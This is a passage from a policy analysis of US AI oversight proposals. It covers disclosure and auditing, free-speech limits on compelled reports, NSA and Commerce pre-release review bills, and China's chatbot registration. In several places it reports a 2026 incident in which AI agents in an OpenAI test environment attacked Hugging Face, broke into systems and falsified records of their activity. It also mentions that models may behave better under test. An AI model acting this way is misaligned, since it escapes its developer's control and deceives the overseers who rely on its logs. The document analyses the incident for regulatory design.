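Many developers have also been outside the system. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, and a 2012 law had made it easier for large companies to stay private by raising the usual limit from 500 shareholders of record to 2,000 and excluding employees who received shares as pay. An investment vehicle also counts as one shareholder, however many people put money into it. The proposal would count those people individually and require a company to register after raising, for example, $1 billion privately. That would bring in the largest developers, but also many companies that have nothing to do with AI. A developer could also come under the rules by listing its shares, but what it had to report would still depend on what matters to investors.

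Congress could solve that problem by requiring companies to disclose specific facts whether or not they are material. It did this for mines in 2010, and safety at the affected mines seems to have improved. A similar law for AI could require listed developers to include the published figures from Part A in their quarterly reports. Companies may also disclose more voluntarily. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a draft guide to deciding which material information about AI belongs in financial and sustainability reports.

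### What an outsider can check

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure takes more work than it appears to. An agency can easily order companies to report relevant information, but its staff need expertise to know what to ask for and a lot of time to check the answers. Finding lies and omissions usually takes auditors or whistleblowers. Securities disclosure works partly because analysts study the reports and shareholders can sue, but AI safety reports have few such checks.

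The US government had trouble listing its own uses of AI. About 30 Stanford students spent more than a year trying to compile a list. A 2020 order then told agencies to publish an inventory, but at most half of those with known uses did so. Customs and Border Protection refused to count its facial scanning as AI. AI developers know their own systems better than most agencies know theirs, but these failures show why a reporting form should define its terms.

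Guha and colleagues also doubt that developers can reliably predict the harm a system will cause. That is a reason to favour questions about what has already happened. An auditor can check the reported number of reviewed changes against the company's logs, repeat a test of the model's abilities, or try to defeat the monitoring. An auditor can also examine the reasoning behind a claim that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, but can't confirm the figure.

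Some of these checks can take fairly little work if auditors use random samples. Suppose a company says that experts reviewed 102,000 changes, but 5% of those reviews never happened. An auditor who checks 100 of the changes at random has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one false entry. If only 1% are false, the chance is 63%. This works only if the log is complete. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their activity, so the company would have to keep its logs where agents cannot change them.

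Outsiders have begun to get more access to AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for a report on the risks from such models, published in May 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

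Embedded evaluators could see things that never reach a report, such as an alert that staff ignored. But these commitments are voluntary and the accord is not legally enforceable, so a developer could restrict the evaluators' access just when they found something serious. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) noted in late September that safety claims still relied on tests by the companies themselves or by outside firms they had chosen. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of having reviewers who depend on the company they review.

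Anthropic's draft bill would turn some of this into law. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers to the department, according to Baker Botts. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes starting with government examiners because no healthy market for independent examiners exists yet. Later, the developer would choose one accredited firm for each type of risk, and the government would usually assign another. Private firms could check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, but only officials could decide whether the plan was good enough, to prevent a company from passing an audit against its own weak promises.

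The government would need enough staff to do this. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Examiners also need the power to make companies act on their findings, since Silicon Valley Bank failed despite many warnings from its supervisors.

### What the First Amendment allows

A reporting law forces companies to speak, and the First Amendment limits when the government can do that. Courts are most lenient when they apply *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts usually apply a stricter test to other compelled statements, and the government often loses.

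A case about minerals shows how much the wording of a required report can matter. In 2010 Congress required listed companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Under the SEC's rule, a company that could not rule this out had to say that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck down that phrase on free-speech grounds in 2014, and again after a rehearing in 2015. The majority thought the phrase made companies accept moral blame for a war. The manufacturers had not challenged the rest of the report on free-speech grounds, so companies still had to investigate and file a report.

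The 2015 decision also limited *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels. A court that followed it might therefore apply a stricter test even to plain facts in a report to an agency. Other courts have applied *Zauderer* more broadly.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California social media law were probably unconstitutional. Those parts required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court reasoned that the answers would reveal a company's opinions on disputed political questions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce these reporting requirements, but the duty to publish terms of service remained.

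In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a few weeks before that decision, the same court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments went to the state instead of the public. But the court added that a duty to measure and report other risks from a service might be acceptable. That comment is encouraging for AI safety reports, though it did not decide the matter.

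SpaceXAI's appeal over California's law on AI training data goes to the same court. The trial court refused to suspend that law, but it did not treat the required disclosures as ordinary factual ones. SB 53 is probably most vulnerable to a legal challenge where it requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, because experts disagree about that risk. California can reply that a company's account of its own tests is much closer to a product warning than to a political opinion.

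Legislators can reduce the danger by asking what happened instead of what the company believes:

| Required opinion | Factual field |
|---|---|
| Is the model safe for your staff to use? | Which safety tests did you run before staff used it, and what were the results? |
| Are your safeguards adequate? | How many of the outside testers' attacks did they stop? |
| How likely are you to lose control of an agent? | How many times did an agent get past a control this quarter? |

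Factual answers are also easier to enforce, because an auditor can prove that a company reported 3 events when it logged 11. A requirement to report facts can still fail in court if the legislature chooses or words them in a way that makes every company look guilty. The report field should therefore say "got past a control" rather than "went rogue", and companies should be free to explain their figures. The regulator can still say that a developer's safeguards are too weak. In the minerals case, the court suggested that the SEC could publish its own list of affected products, which would have put the judgment in the government's words.

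## Pre-approval of AI models in force and in proposal

As of early December 2026, no US law requires a developer to get permission before training, using or releasing an AI model. The federal government has a voluntary arrangement for examining models early. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make review compulsory or let officials stop a dangerous model. China already reviews chatbots and similar services before the public can use them.

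### The June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Some of those partners run critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026).

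The order is mainly about computer security. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help attackers or defenders, and early access gives defenders time to repair their systems before everyone else has the model.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop classified tests to decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq. Secret tests make it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold. They also prevent outsiders from knowing which models qualify, or which developers have declined to take part.

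Agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore share nothing without breaking a rule, and the order does not let officials delay a release even if test results are alarming.

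### China's registration of public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as most general chatbots could in practice, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system.

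The provider begins by testing its own model. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that attacks the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

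The provider then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national office for a final review. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model follows a simpler procedure at the provincial office.

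According to the regulator, 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and another 105 apps had used the simpler procedure. The total for services had reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures count only successes, and without the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals, nobody outside the agency can tell how strict the review is.

The Chinese system shows that a government can review AI services before release, at roughly one per working day. It is weaker evidence that such reviews can prevent catastrophes, because the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, and an agent that breaks into computers might pass them easily. The measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

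### American bills for review before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

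The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The US regulated new chemicals this way until 2016, when Congress stopped allowing companies to proceed just because EPA had missed its deadline.

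Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the NSA less time and less power. Developers would have to give the agency access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer "voluntary security guidance", which the developer could ignore. The bill requires notice rather than approval, because NSA delays could not hold up a release if the developer had given access on time.

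A developer that skipped this step would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the guidance. Over a year, the minimum fine would be $36.5 million, less than 0.2% of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion.

Warner's bill defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of the computation used to train it. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop tests for these abilities. The definition would cover a small firm's model that is very good at designing viruses, whereas rules based on spending or computing power tend to miss such a model. But a developer might not know whether the law applied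 to its model until someone tested it.

The bill would also create a secure test site where companies that run critical infrastructure could see how a new model affects their own systems before the model is released. They could then fix some weaknesses even if the NSA never objected to a model.

An older Senate bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would use the Department of Energy instead. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the department would have to start an evaluation programme within 90 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill proposes fines of at least $1 million a day.

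### Powers to stop a model

Other proposals would let developers proceed by default but allow officials to intervene in an emergency. Anthropic's draft bill would grant the narrowest such power. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that escape their developer's control.

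To suspend the model, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend it. The FTC faces a similar burden to stop a merger, but companies must notify it and wait before they merge. Baker Botts mentions no such wait in Anthropic's draft, so officials might have very little time to get to court. The need for a judge protects developers, including Anthropic, from arbitrary or political decisions.

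Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use without a judge's approval if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment that the danger exists. If the developer receives one on 1 March, it has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order repeatedly but must make a new finding each time.

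Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a mistaken order could stop a developer's work for six weeks without a judge looking at the evidence. But a Secretary who did nothing would lose the power to keep the model suspended, and could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. Without this rule, a developer could evade the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The bill's reporting rules are broader than California's too, because any loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

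Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

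### Proposals that require permission

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would control development as well as release. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which the summary defines partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

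The agency's head would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could change the threshold as the technology improved, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Developers would have to give the agency complete access to their data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

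A ban on superintelligence meant for future systems might cover some that already exist, depending on how a court combined the criteria in the definition. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, those criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without authorization. The models in the Hugging Face attack did the second.

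The sponsors argue that voluntary promises are not enough. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. A company decides for itself when such a promise applies and can withdraw it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license AI companies as well as their models. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government test facilities before release.

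Charters would let the government judge a developer's management and security as a whole, as bank supervisors do. But the plan does not define "AI company", and it covers much more than safety, including who sits on company boards and whether AI developers may own search engines. Requiring an act of Congress for each large developer would also make approval depend heavily on politics.

| Proposal | What it controls | Who decides | Test | If the reviewer is late |
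|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American AI Security Act** | Release and major updates | NSA | Could the model enable serious cyberattacks or help make certain weapons? | The developer may release the model |
| **Warner's bill** | Release | The developer, after NSA advice | None for release | The developer may release the model |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Release and use | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Near-term risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The developer may carry on |
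| **FRONTIER Act** | Training, internal use and release | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may carry on, and any existing order lapses |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Advanced development and release | New federal agency | Rules the agency would write, and a ban on superintelligence | The pause continues |
| **National AI Charter Act** | The company, and release of high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority | Charter conditions, and proof of safety for high-risk systems | The company would presumably have to wait |

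### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and several were not yet bills. Anthropic's draft was private, and Jayapal had published only a framework. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees, and Warner's bill had been with the Senate Commerce Committee since July, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. Sanders and Casar had introduced theirs in both chambers in September. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

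Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune will no longer lead the majority or Cruz chair the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, so their draft will need new backers or a new deal.

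The FRONTIER Act had bipartisan support and 11 co-sponsors in November. But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan, one of its two authors, was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump is unlikely to welcome a licensing law, since he disclaimed licensing in his own order, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Bills with Republican sponsors therefore have better prospects than the Sanders and Casar plan, despite the large Democratic majority.

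### Whether AI fits the approval model

Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The regulator's power to refuse gives companies a reason to test carefully, and a company with many future products also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

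Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works under conditions that AI may not meet. A drug is a particular molecule, so a reviewer knows what to examine, and results from thousands of patients all concern the same product. An AI model can change after approval if a customer trains it further or connects it to software that lets it act on its own. Regulators must then decide whether the modified model counts as a new one and whether old test results still apply.

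Risk is also harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug reviewers have decades of data on how often medicines damage the liver and how severely. For AI, nobody can confidently assign probabilities to many of the possible harms, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

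Regulators also need to know that development and testing are taking place. A large drug trial is hard to run in secret because hospitals, doctors and funders take part, and insurers rarely pay for an unapproved drug. AI developers do most of their testing inside the company and guard the details. But a very large training run uses so much computing power that the data centre's owner could notice it and tell the regulator.

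Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval may still become workable for AI as testing improves and regulators gain experience.

Cole Salvador was more optimistic in *Certified Safe* (2024), arguing that AI development has natural points for checks. Only the largest projects would need approval, once before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue after deployment. Salvador admitted that it would be hard to specify when a model is ready for deployment, to test it reliably, and to stop companies from deploying models without permission.

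### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Some of the obstacles Carpenter and Ezell described have shrunk. In 2024 they thought regulators knew little about the structure of the AI industry. California and the EU now require the largest developers to report on their safety practices, and several developers have let outside evaluators examine their internal models. Regulators therefore know better whom to regulate and can see somewhat more of what these companies do.

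They also have some record of failures, which reviewers could study to design better tests. That record isn't enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because no known incident has come close to the harm that the bills describe. For example, reviewers can't work out how often a break-in will shut down a hospital by counting minor break-ins.

Defining the product to be approved has become harder. Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better with more computing power, so a test that uses little of it may understate what a customer with much more can do. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also worked together, so a reviewer who tested one agent at a time might have missed the danger. Reviewers may need to approve a group of agents together with its tools, computing budget and internet access.

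The biggest change concerns models that never go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that a failed drug usually harms nobody once it is shelved, whereas somebody could steal an unreleased model. They therefore already saw a case for controlling some kinds of development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face using an internal model that nobody had stolen.

This also weakens Salvador's two-gate plan as it stands. Large training runs and public releases are still easy to identify, but developers now use new models for important work between the two. A model could pass the training gate and spend months writing the company's software before it reached the deployment gate.

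### Delay and irreversible harm

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of most new technology regulation, objects that pre-approval would delay releases without making models safer. Some delay is certain. The longest review under the American AI Security Act is about as long as the gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If five developers each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year, and each review took 60 days, the NSA would have about five reviews open at any time (30 × 60/365).

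Whether safety would improve depends on the reviewers. If they repeat tests that the developer has already run and have no better idea of what to look for, the review prevents no more harm than a published report would, and under the break-even rule it isn't worth any delay. A further objection to Warner's bill is that a developer could ignore the NSA's advice.

Delay can still help, even if the reviewers never block anything. If hospitals and power companies can use a new model during a three-week delay to find and repair their own weaknesses, that could prevent attacks. Government reviewers may also know things that developers do not, such as which weaknesses in foreign or domestic networks matter most. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

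Supporters of review reply that disclosure comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. This argument is most convincing for "open-weight" models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. If a report published after release shows that such a model can help design a virus, the government can order the developer to stop distributing it, but thousands of people may already have copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also be too late unless it came before the release.

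A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter within hours. Delaying its release therefore brings less benefit than delaying a model whose weights anyone can download, though some harms could still happen before anyone noticed the problem. Applying the same review to both would be too strict for hosted models or too lenient for downloadable ones.

### Training, internal use or release

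Legislators also have to choose the stage at which a developer must stop for a review, because reviewers can examine different things at each stage.

| Stage | What reviewers can examine | What they could prevent | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | The training plan, the security of the site and the planned tests | Training a powerful model where spies could easily steal it | Abilities that nobody predicted |
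| **Before internal use** | The model, its access to company systems, and the monitoring of it | Giving a poorly controlled agent broad access | Theft or escape during earlier training and tests |
| **Before release** | The model and the safeguards for customers | Misuse by customers, and the release of dangerous weights | Everything that happened inside the company beforehand |

A release review would miss the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model behind most of the attack, so it would have had no reason to submit that model under the American AI Security Act or Warner's bill. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before the attack began, was also involved. A review of Sol might have found that it was good at hacking. But OpenAI was testing for that ability, and the harm occurred because the test environment did not contain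 the agents. A reviewer deciding whether the public should have the model would not normally inspect that environment.

A release review could encourage more internal use. A developer that must wait 60 days to sell a model can meanwhile use it to write software or train the next one. The longer and less predictable the review, the more a company gains from keeping its best model in-house, where fewer outsiders can see what it does.

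A review before training would come early enough to prevent all of this, but there would be no model to test. Officials could check whether the company had secured its computers and planned its safety tests, but not what the model would be able to do. Waiting for approval could also be expensive. A $10 billion data centre that lasts five years costs about $5.5 million a day, so leaving it idle for 30 days would waste about $164 million. A developer could avoid much of this loss by applying early or using the computers for other work.

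Reviewing internal use would most directly address the danger that appeared in 2026. None of the American bills requires a specific review at that stage, though the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend internal use, and the Sanders and Casar bill would put all advanced development under an agency's supervision. Under a milder rule, like the FDA's for early drug trials, a developer would notify the agency before giving a new model access to important systems and could go ahead after a fixed period unless the agency objected.

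"Use" would be hard to define. Engineers run a new model thousands of times while building it, and they can't wait 30 days each time. Exempting tests and covering only real work would leave a gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. The rule would probably have to depend on what the model can access, such as the internet, the company's training code or the systems that monitor it, regardless of whether the company calls the run a test.
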